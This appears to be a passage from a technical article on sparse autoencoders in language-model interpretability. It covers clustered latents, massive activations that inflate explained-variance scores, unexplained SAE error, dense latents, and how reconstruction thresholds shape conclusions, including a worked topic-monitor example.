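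A second version could use real words from Prieto and colleagues' word records. Researchers would give each of the 10,000 words a random direction in a space of, say, 768 dimensions, add up the directions of the words in each record, and train an SAE on the sums. The features would then be known and have the correlations of real text. Single records would probably work better than blocks of 20, which contain many more active words. Researchers could then test the missed words in the same way, with subject categories in place of topics. This would be the most direct check of whether the finding about poorly reconstructed words carries over to SAEs.

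## Clusters of related features in language-model dictionaries

SAE dictionaries trained on real language models also contain clusters of related directions, which Anthropic observed in 2023 in a one-layer model. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Anthropic called this "feature splitting". In a UMAP plot of all three dictionaries, the base64 latents formed a cluster, as did the latents for Arabic script and for many other specific contexts.

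Prieto and colleagues cite these clusters as an example of what constructive interference could explain. But a latent's direction depends on both the SAE and the language model, so the clusters could have several causes.

### Latents that are active in the same passages

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that tend to be active together also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 41 latents active on average. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text dataset, and divided the documents into blocks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block.

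Of the five measures of co-occurrence that they tried, the phi coefficient matched the geometry best. It is the ordinary correlation between two variables that are either present or absent:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b))

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks where both latents are active, m₀₀ is the number where neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ are the numbers where only one is. Out of N blocks, one latent is active in a and the other in b.

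For example, suppose one latent is active in 20 of 1,000 blocks, another in 50, and both in 15. Their phi coefficient is 0.46. If they were unrelated, they would share about one block, and phi would be 0. A simpler measure is the share of blocks in which the two latents are either both active or both inactive. It would be 0.96 for the related pair and 0.93 for the unrelated pair, a small difference because most latents are inactive in most blocks.

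Li and colleagues then grouped the latents by phi alone, without using their directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They called these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

They compared the lobes with the geometry in two ways:

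- They grouped the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how much information one grouping gives about the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that of randomly permuted labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction and tested it on the fifth of the latents that they had held out. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

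These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely activity and direction match. With thousands of latents, even moderate agreement is many standard deviations above chance. If both methods divided 16,384 latents into two equal groups, agreement on 64% of the latents instead of the expected 50% would be about 954 standard deviations above chance.

The two or three lobes are also too broad to show whether subjects such as medicine and astronomy have their own regions. There is some evidence of structure at a smaller scale, since latents with similar directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0.

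### Possible causes of the clusters

One would expect this result if the language model, like the bottleneck autoencoder, gave similar directions to features that occur together. When the features are words coded as present or absent, the correlations that determine the linear autoencoder's solution are phi coefficients. However, Li and colleagues say they haven't explained why the structure forms.

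Anthropic also proposed that latents cluster because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, several latents might be active on periods in different contexts, but all of them should make a capital letter more likely to come next, so they would produce similar activations. Anthropic thought that both correlated activity and these shared "output actions" contribute to the clusters.

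It is hard to tell whether latents have similar directions because they co-occur or because they support similar predictions, since passages with similar words usually call for similar predictions. Comparing latents for periods in recipes and periods in court rulings wouldn't settle the question. These latents are rarely active in the same passage, so direct co-occurrence couldn't explain their directions being close, but indirect co-occurrence might. Both occur alongside capital letters and other signs of a new sentence, and indirect co-occurrence of this kind was enough to bring synonyms together in latent semantic analysis.

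The SAE itself could also create clusters, since hedging makes the latents of correlated features more similar. Co-occurrence can also be a result of similar directions rather than their cause, because an input that activates one latent will often activate others with similar directions. Measuring co-occurrence in blocks of 256 tokens doesn't prevent this, because latents active on the same token are also active in the same block. Counting only pairs active on different tokens would reduce the problem.

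A cluster might be a single feature split across several latents. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), language models represent some quantities along curves or surfaces, and each SAE latent covers only part of one. For temperature, one latent covers cold weather and another covers extreme heat. Goodfire grouped latents by dependencies in when they are active and used the groups to recover such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. Treating each latent in such a group as a separate feature would be misleading, because the latents are related by representing different parts of the same variable.

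### Whether positions matter to the model

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) concludes that a list of features does not fully explain a model's activations, because the positions of the features also need explaining. In its thought experiment, a perfect SAE is used to build a copy of the activations with the same features active on the same inputs, but with each feature given a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. According to the essay, the copy would contain less relevant information than the original and be less useful to a model.

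The essay's main evidence is that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. Superposition by itself doesn't predict this order, though it would not be surprising for all seven days to have similar directions. The essay also cites feature splitting and the detailed structure in UMAP plots, which should look random if the features' positions held no further information.

The essay considers whether the correlations between features might be enough to determine their positions, and later work has made this more plausible. Prieto and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues both obtained ordered circles of months from co-occurrence alone, so an ordered circle no longer requires a separate explanation. A model might still use the circle, whatever its origin.

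Apollo Research also describes how an SAE could find clusters that are not the model's own units. In a space where the distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. Any clustering method would find "boats" and "blue things", but only because the space is organized by meaning. The same could be true of an SAE's latents to the extent that training an SAE resembles clustering.

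### Structure without correlated inputs

Some structure comes from the task. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, and a linear function of the activations can estimate it. In their account, presence-coding features form meaningful patterns only if they are correlated and the network has limited capacity, while value-coding features form patterns even when the inputs are uncorrelated and nothing is in superposition.

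Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities to predict in which of eight compass directions one city lay from another. Each pair appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two cities regularly appeared together. They then fitted a linear function that predicted the coordinates of some of the cities from the network's vectors. The function had an R² of 0.98 on cities left out of the fit. The network had in effect learned a map, which makes sense because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction.

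Another network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. If each number is an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the network can do this with sines and cosines. Plotting the numbers by their sine and cosine values gives a circle, although no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other pair.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the networks used these values by keeping only the dimensions that encode them, or by removing only those dimensions.

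| Task | Accuracy of the intact network | Only the value dimensions kept | Only the value dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Most of the accuracy survived the loss of over 90% of the dimensions, so these structures are what the networks compute with.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the features' co-occurrence. If it doesn't, the structure probably comes from the task. This test works well for the cities but less well for a language model, because the model's task is to predict the same text that produces the correlations. For example, December occurs near January in text, and a model may also need the order of the months to answer questions about dates. A match with co-occurrence, such as the one Li and colleagues found, is therefore compatible with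 both explanations. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that one feature could be of both kinds. For example, the vector for a city might indicate that the city is present and also have a component for its location.

In an ablation like the one in the table, researchers could remove the component that the code and mathematics lobes' latents share, and compare the damage with that from removing a random component of the same size. This would show whether the model uses the shared component, but not how it arose.

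### A dispute over controls

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, and reported another kind of structure. They used these vectors to estimate one for each of 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The vector for "mammal", for example, was roughly the vector for the broader category "animal" plus a component at right angles to it. The members of a category, such as different kinds of animal, formed the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

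In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories that shouldn't have this structure. One set was emotions, where joy and sadness should be opposites rather than perpendicular. Another was nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They found right angles in both sets and polytopes in the nonsense categories. Both patterns also appeared for animals when they replaced the model's trained vectors with random ones.

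They gave two reasons why right angles are easy to obtain. First, Park and colleagues had whitened the vectors before measuring angles, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. This pushes them toward right angles. Second, random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space as large as Gemma's, where their cosine similarity is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Polytopes are also easy to obtain, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

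Categories can produce right angles regardless of what their words mean. Suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. All four words are "animals" and two are also "mammals". The dot product of the "animal" vector with itself is 1/4, and so is its dot product with the "mammal" vector, so the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to "animal". This would be true of any four words with such vectors, because it depends only on the "mammal" words being among the "animal" words.

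Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a second version of the paper added several. One shuffled the vectors among the words, which kept the overlap between categories but removed their meaning. The right angles remained, as expected from the example. When the team then estimated parent and child concepts from separately chosen words, only the real vectors kept their right angles.

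In this example, if "animal" is the average of two words and "mammal" is a third word, perpendicular word vectors give a dot product of 0 between the concepts. The difference between the concepts then has a cosine similarity of −0.58 with "animal", far from a right angle. It can be at a right angle to "animal" only if the mammal word shares a component with the other animal words. The real vectors passed this test, so their right angles do reflect meaning. Park's reply described the polytopes as a natural consequence of how the paper defines its vectors, and offered no comparable test for them.

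Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, then explained the surviving result without assuming that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. They found that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, and in their fitted model each additional step reduces the co-occurrence measure by about 70%. Vectors built only from this pattern had nearly the same right angles as Gemma's, even when the words were sampled separately.

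Nava and Wyart's theory also predicts the order of the principal components. After a component that reflects how general a word is, the next ones separate broad branches, such as plants and animals. Later components separate birds from fish, and then daisies from poppies. Gemma's vectors matched this prediction far better than shuffled vectors did. This order would explain how a poorly reconstructed feature could keep its general subject. A network that stores only the leading components would place "daisy" among the plants but could not distinguish it from "poppy". Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on single words, not on SAE latents.

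### Better baselines for clusters

The shuffled baseline with separately chosen words was informative because it removed the meaning of the categories and little else. Li and colleagues used permuted labels and random directions, which remove much more. These baselines break every link between a latent's direction and its activity, including any link that the SAE creates. Beating them shows that a link exists, but not that it comes from the language model.

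An SAE with fixed random decoder directions, like the one described in the previous section, would be a stricter baseline. Its directions can't reflect anything learned in training, so any match between direction and co-occurrence would have to come from similar directions responding to similar inputs. The word data proposed in that section, where each word has a random direction, could serve as a second baseline to measure the effect of hedging. Only the part of the match that exceeds both baselines would be evidence about the language model's own geometry.

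Cluster names also need a control, such as a few random categories, because people can find a common theme in many lists.

### Stability as a substitute for R-squared

These findings do not show how well the SAE reconstructs the features in a cluster. Researchers can see where a latent lies, but without the language model's true features they cannot calculate a per-feature R² to compare with that position.

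Some recent work instead examines whether the same latents reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. In Anthropic's earlier results, which looked more favorable, the typical latent in a dictionary of 4,096 had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in a dictionary for a separately trained model. The two figures measure different things, and a dictionary 32 times larger has many more ways to divide up the same activations.

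*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing partially reconstructed features. It estimates the probability that a latent similar to a given one would appear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings, rather than to broader meanings.

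The unstable latents still carried some signal. On synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that different runs can recover the same small subspace but divide it into different latents, so a latent's direction can vary between runs even when the subspace containing it is stable. PCA has a similar ambiguity when several components have equal variance.

This resembles the finding about poorly reconstructed words, since in both cases something that contributes little to reconstruction still has a non-arbitrary position. But a small contribution is not the same as a low R², because a latent for a rare feature contributes little even if it detects the feature perfectly. Also, a reproducible subspace for rare spellings is not a semantic cluster.

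Activation frequency alone doesn't predict a latent's stability very well. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a classifier used six statistics from a single training run to predict which latents would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only activation frequency. Stability also depended on the SAE's settings, rising with more training data when 64 or 128 latents could be active at once but staying near zero with 256.

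Li and colleagues sorted the latents of an SAE with an average of 176 active latents by frequency, then measured where the latents' directions lay among the principal components of the activations. The last third lay closer to the leading components than the others did. If they sorted from most to least frequent, this third contains the rarest latents, which therefore rely more on the directions that account for most of the shared variation. That would fit the idea that rare features take their positions from more common ones, although they offer no explanation for the pattern.

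Researchers could approximate a per-feature R² by choosing properties visible in the text, such as whether a passage mentions Christmas. They would fit one linear decoder for the property to the model's original activations and another to the SAE's reconstruction, then compare the two R² scores on new text. A large drop would show that the SAE had lost much of the information about Christmas, but not that the language model represents Christmas as a single feature.

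## Massive activations: 99.96% of variance explained, a third of the content missing

Rare features add little to an SAE's explained variance, so explained variance can be high even when the SAE misses many of them. In many language models, explained variance is even less informative because most of the variance comes from a few enormous activations that contain almost no information about the text.

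### A few very large numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called these numbers massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their rough criterion is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 activations. The median magnitude was 0.2, the largest was about 2,600, and at most four activations met the criterion.

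In that model, massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. Other models use different dimensions and sometimes other tokens with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". The large values appear abruptly after one of the early layers and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

The values also barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model's accuracy on five question-answering tests stayed at 68.9%. Setting them to zero instead reduced it to 36.8%. The model therefore depends on these values but uses them as constants. Later layers direct most of their attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) to the tokens with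 massive activations.

A large constant value adds a lot of variance when only a few tokens have it. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, for a total variance of 1,024. If one token in a hundred also has a value of 2,500 in one dimension, this adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,500², or about 62,000. That dimension then accounts for 98% of the total. If two dimensions are affected, their large values occur on the same tokens and in nearly fixed proportions, so the first principal component captures almost all of their variance.

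### Splitting the score in two

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, with four latents per dimension and 64 active latents per token. Their text came from WikiText-103, which was also used in the experiment with poorly reconstructed words.

They divided the variance of the activations into the part along the first principal component and the rest, which they call content. Let w be the first component's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction of the total is then a weighted average:

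U(total) = w × U(first component) + (1 − w) × U(content)

The formula is exact, because errors along the component are at right angles to errors outside it and their squares add up. The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. The first term is therefore negligible, and

U(total) ≈ (1 − w) × U(content)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, leaving 0.037% of the total and 33.0% of the content unexplained. Dividing 0.037% by 33.0% gives 1 − w = 0.11%, the share of the variance outside the first component. This agrees with the direct measurement of 99.888% of the variance on that component.

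An SAE that reconstructed only the first component would have explained 99.89% of the variance. The thousands of other latents in the dictionary raised that by just 0.07 percentage points.

| Model | Variance on the first component | Explained, total | Explained, content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74% |
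| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

Comparing models by total variance explained is also misleading. Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest total in the table but the lowest score for content, while Gemma-2-9B has the lowest total but scores higher on content than three of the other models.

"Content" is a reasonable name for the remainder. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the average activations of short texts to predict their sentiment, topic or emotion. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3% without the first component, and 38.7% with the first component alone, which is close to guessing. The model still needs the first component, because replacing its value with the average on every token raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. An SAE therefore has to reconstruct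 this component, but doing so is little evidence that it reconstructs the rest well.

### Important latents that don't recur

Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then looked for matches in SAEs trained from other random starting points, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match.

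In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Results were similar in four other models. This is surprising, because one would expect the latents that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find again.

Their explanation is that an SAE can build the first component from many different sets of latents. Let v be the component's direction and a its value on some token. One latent along v with an activation of a would reconstruct it exactly. So would two latents at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides of it:

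a × (0.5v + 0.87u) + a × (0.5v − 0.87u) = a × v

The two u terms cancel, so u can be any direction perpendicular to v, and another run may learn a different u. If the two choices of u are perpendicular, latents from the two runs have a cosine similarity of at most 0.25, so they don't match even though both runs reconstruct the component perfectly.

The same example shows why such latents seem important. Setting one of them to zero removes half of the component and leaves an uncancelled 0.87a along u, where the original activations had no component. The squared error is a², the same as removing both latents. With latents at 80 degrees to v, removing one causes about eight times the squared error of removing both.

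Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each model's dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. To test the role of cancellation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay outside the first component. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

A second test added a penalty on total activation during training. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly. The pair in the example needs a total activation of 2a, while a single latent along v needs only a, so the penalty should discourage tiling. In GPT-2, it raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, and it changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Many more latents became partly aligned with the component, rather than one aligned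 latent replacing the tiles, but most of them now recurred across runs.

The size of the problem depends on how one removes a latent. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with other nonzero values from the same latent instead of with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred without any correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. The problem is also confined to the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important latents, 60% recurred, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary.

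### Training without the first component

The proposed correction, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, is to subtract the first component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output.

| Model | Top 50 that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, bypass | Reduction in unexplained content | Reduction in damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
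| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The last column shows how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. Only Qwen-2.5-7B shows large improvements in reconstruction and in the model's loss. In the other models, the bypass mainly changes which latents rank highest. Even in Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass leaves 22% of the content unexplained.

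The bypass stores one extra number per token, which could account for part of the improvement. When Delisle and Tan allowed only 63 active latents plus the component, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99% of its gain in content reconstruction and three other models kept 68% to 80%, so most of the improvement does not come from the extra number. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for the first component, which leaves almost none for the content.

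For an existing SAE, researchers can leave latents out of the ranking if their squared cosine similarity with the first component is 0.01 or more. After this filtering, between 77.5% and 96% of the remaining top 50 latents recurred. This needs no retraining, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

Neither correction made the dictionary as a whole more stable. Even with the bypass, only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred. Automatic descriptions of the top latents predicted their activity better in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

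The problem is weak in the two Gemma-2 models, whose top latents recurred more often than the rest of the dictionary even without a correction. Their first component accounts for a smaller share of the variance, and in Gemma-2-2B that share falls from 77% to 15% without the start-of-text tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B are in between. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents recurred.

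Many public SAEs avoid most of the distortion in explained variance. For typical dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's set for GPT-2, the unexplained fraction of the content was only 2% to 5% higher than that of the total. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice that of the total. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each token's activations before encoding them, which removes the huge differences in size between tokens. To interpret a published score, readers therefore need to know how the researchers scaled the activations and which tokens they counted.

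### The contrast with the WikiText words

The poorly reconstructed WikiText words had low scores but meaningful positions. By contrast, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B scored nearly perfectly but missed a third of the content, and their important latents mostly differed between runs. Both results arise because minimizing squared error favors the directions with the most variance.

If Prieto and colleagues' explanation is right, the leading directions in the word data correspond to broad subjects, so a rare word keeps its subject when the network projects it onto them. By contrast, the leading component of Qwen-2.5-7B's middle layer mainly separates tokens with massive activations from all the others. Projecting a feature onto it would show how the feature relates to those tokens, but almost nothing about the feature's subject. Low-variance features can therefore get meaningful positions from the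 leading components only if those components are meaningful.

Very large values can also distort cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's representations of words in context. Clusters of these representations could mostly reflect those dimensions, so it makes sense to remove or rescale them first.

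### The unexplained part

The missing third of Qwen-2.5-7B's content is spread unevenly across tokens. Delisle and Tan found that the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations have about 18 times as much squared error per token outside the first component as ordinary tokens, and account for roughly a quarter of the total. They also account for two thirds of the improvement from the bypass. But most of the missing content is on ordinary tokens, so massive activations can't be the only cause.

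In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the activations could predict an SAE's error vector, which is the original activations minus the reconstruction. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

To see why this is informative, suppose an SAE has no latent for "Christmas" and leaves the feature out completely. On a passage about Christmas, the error then contains the "Christmas" direction multiplied by the feature's value. If that direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, its dot product with the activations gives that value, so a linear function can predict this part of the error. Errors from latents that switch on or off at the wrong inputs are harder to predict this way, because switching isn't linear.

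Engels and colleagues summarize their result by saying that about half of the error vector is predictable. The share ranged from 15% to 72% of its variance and was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, at 70% to 95%. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activations, which is too low for the error to come only from SAEs shrinking everything slightly. The error would then be a small copy of the activations, and the similarity would be about 1.

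The predictable part probably includes many features that the SAE hasn't learned. In the middle layers, it shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was fixed. Larger dictionaries also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding latents won't shrink the unpredictable part, and some of the predictable part will remain even in very large dictionaries.

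Other evidence for a difference between the two parts is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and these SAEs left 54% of the predictable part and 59% of the unpredictable part unexplained. Automatic descriptions of the latents were about five percentage points better for the predictable part. Both parts hurt the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

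Choosing the active latents with a slower, more thorough method reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part, so poor choices by the encoder explain little of that part.

These results can't be added directly to the figures for Qwen-2.5-7B, because Engels and colleagues skipped the first 200 tokens of every text. This probably removed most massive activations in models that have them mainly on the first token. Delisle and Tan later found that the next 64 principal components left 59% of Qwen-2.5-7B's content unexplained, compared with 32% for the standard SAE in the same test, so the content outside the first component isn't mostly a few more strong directions.

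Neither team tested whether the missing features group by subject. Features without a latent should appear in the predictable part of the error, so that would be a good place to look. Researchers could average the predicted error over passages on each subject and check whether related subjects give similar directions. They would need to compare the result with the original activations, because those are already similar for related passages.

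### Dense latents and principal components

Some latents respond to principal components directly. SAEs usually contain some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, although training is supposed to make activity rare. Researchers had suspected that dense latents were side effects of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The density therefore comes from the language model's activations, although this test alone can't show that the model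 uses the dense latents' subspace.

Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for positive values along a line and another for negative values. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this for an SAE that encodes a single number. The solution has one latent if the number is rarely active and two opposite latents if it is often active. Such pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

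Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents by function. Some track a token's position in the sentence or the text, and others respond to parts of speech or promote words that start with a certain letter. One group lies almost entirely within the leading principal components, and some latents in that group reconstruct the first component.

Those latents reconstruct the same component as the tiles, but they point along it and are much more stable than the tiles. Delisle and Tan found that latents closely aligned with the first component recurred in every run. Only five of their ten dictionaries had any such latents, and the Gemma-2-2B dictionary had two.

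If two SAE latents point in opposite directions and are each often active, they are probably the positive and negative halves of one quantity, and counting them as separate features would be a mistake. Opposite pairs in a ReLU bottleneck network, by contrast, can be unrelated features.

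## What a reconstruction threshold decides

All of these experiments produce continuous scores, but their best-known results are often counts of the words or latents on one side of a cut-off.

| Case | Score | Threshold | What passed | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of WikiText words | R² of each word | 0.3 | No count given | Words that failed still cluster by subject |
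| WikiText words in 800 dimensions | R² with a linear or non-linear decoder | 0.5 | 522 words with a linear decoder, 4,073 more with a non-linear one | How much each word depends on its context |
| Definition of superposition | R² with the best decoder | 1 − ε, with ε left open | The twelve months, at 0.98 | Whether a network can use features that fail |
| Synthetic features of varying frequency | Cosine similarity with the closest latent | 0.8 | 7–9% of features for three SAE designs, 43% for the fourth | Whether the latent is active on the right inputs |
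| GPT-2's 50 most important latents | Cosine similarity with the closest latent from another run | 0.7 | About 3 of 50 | Both runs reconstruct the same component |
| Dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B | Explained variance | None | 99.96% of the variance | A third of the content is missing |

Prieto and colleagues chose the thresholds for words, Korznikov and colleagues chose the threshold for synthetic features, and Delisle and Tan chose the threshold for repeated runs.

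Cosine similarity and R² aren't on a common scale. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a feature covers 64% (0.8²) of the squared length of the feature's direction. In a linear network, a word with an R² of 0.3 has a correlation of about 0.55 with its reconstruction.

### Moving the threshold

In the earlier two-topic example, all twenty words have an R² of 0.28. With a threshold of 0.25, we would conclude that the network represents all of them, and with a threshold of 0.30 that it represents none. The feature directions and the network's outputs are the same in both cases.

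The definition of superposition also depends on a chosen tolerance, ε. The months are in linear superposition if ε is 0.05, but not if it is 0.01.

Cosine thresholds vary too. The latent for Christmas passages described earlier, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, would pass a threshold of 0.7 but fail one of 0.8. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bal (2026) used a threshold of 0.9 for synthetic features and 0.5 for concepts in GPT-2. Even at 0.5, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match.

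Scores near a threshold are also uncertain. Suppose a network reconstructs a rare word perfectly in 30% of the passages that contain it and outputs zero in the rest, which gives an R² of about 0.3. If the validation data contain only 20 independent passages with the word, the measured R² has a standard error of about 0.10. Two words that the network reconstructs equally well could easily score 0.2 and 0.4.

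Thresholds are still useful when people have to decide which features to rely on, but the right threshold depends on what they need the features for.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose someone builds a monitor, a program that reads a network's hidden state and raises an alarm when a certain property is present. Ten percent of passages are about medicine. Ten medical words, including "warfarin", a drug that prevents blood clots, occur only in these passages. Each word has a 20% chance of appearing in a given medical passage, independently of the other nine. As in the two-topic example, the ten words share one direction, so the hidden state records only how many of them the passage contains. Each word then has an R² of 0.27.

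| The monitor must detect | It raises an alarm at | Share of cases it catches | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | One medical word or more | 89% | 100% |
| "Warfarin" | One medical word or more | 100% | 22% |
| "Warfarin" | Four medical words or more | 26% | 43% |

Discarding all ten words because they score below 0.3 would be an error, since it would mean giving up a topic monitor that has no false alarms and misses only the medical passages that contain none of the words.

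The ten words' directions coincide perfectly, but this clustering doesn't mean that each word can be detected reliably. A monitor for "warfarin" would be wrong in 78% of its alarms. A stricter rule would make the alarms more reliable but miss about three quarters of the passages that contain the word. A better decoder wouldn't help, because the hidden state is the same whichever of the ten words is present.

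Scoring the property that the monitor needs, which is the topic, avoids both errors here. The topic is also a feature, and the best linear decoder recovers it with an R² of 0.69, far above the R² for any of the topic's words.

When someone can name a property in advance, training a detector on labeled examples usually works better than searching for a suitable latent. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) on 500 concepts, in which five such methods, each trained on small synthetic datasets, beat SAE latents at detection. SAEs, however, can suggest properties that nobody had thought to monitor.

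### Four claims and their tests

One could make four different claims about a word that has a low R² but lies in a meaningful cluster. The two-topic network supports only the first.

| Claim | Test | Result in the two-topic network |
|---|---|---|
| The category can be read | Train a decoder to predict the category | Passes |
| The word can be told from its cluster mates | Swap the word for a cluster mate and check whether a decoder can tell | Fails, because the hidden state doesn't change |
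| The word is recovered without context | Present the word alone or in unrelated passages | Fails, with an output of 0.1 instead of 1 |
| The network uses the word | Change the word's part of the hidden state and measure the effect on behavior | Not applicable, because there are no later layers |

In the first test, the decoder could succeed by relying on frequent, well-reconstructed words, and that success would not be evidence about the poorly reconstructed ones. Researchers should therefore test it on passages where only low-scoring words indicate the category, and leave those words out of its training data.

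The second test swaps one word for another in the same passage, so a decoder can't succeed by guessing from the surrounding words. The swap changes the hidden state by the difference between the two words' directions. Even a small difference could be enough for the decoder to tell the words apart, unless other words often move the hidden state the same way. Researchers therefore need to measure the decoder's accuracy over many passages and compare it with the 50% expected by chance.

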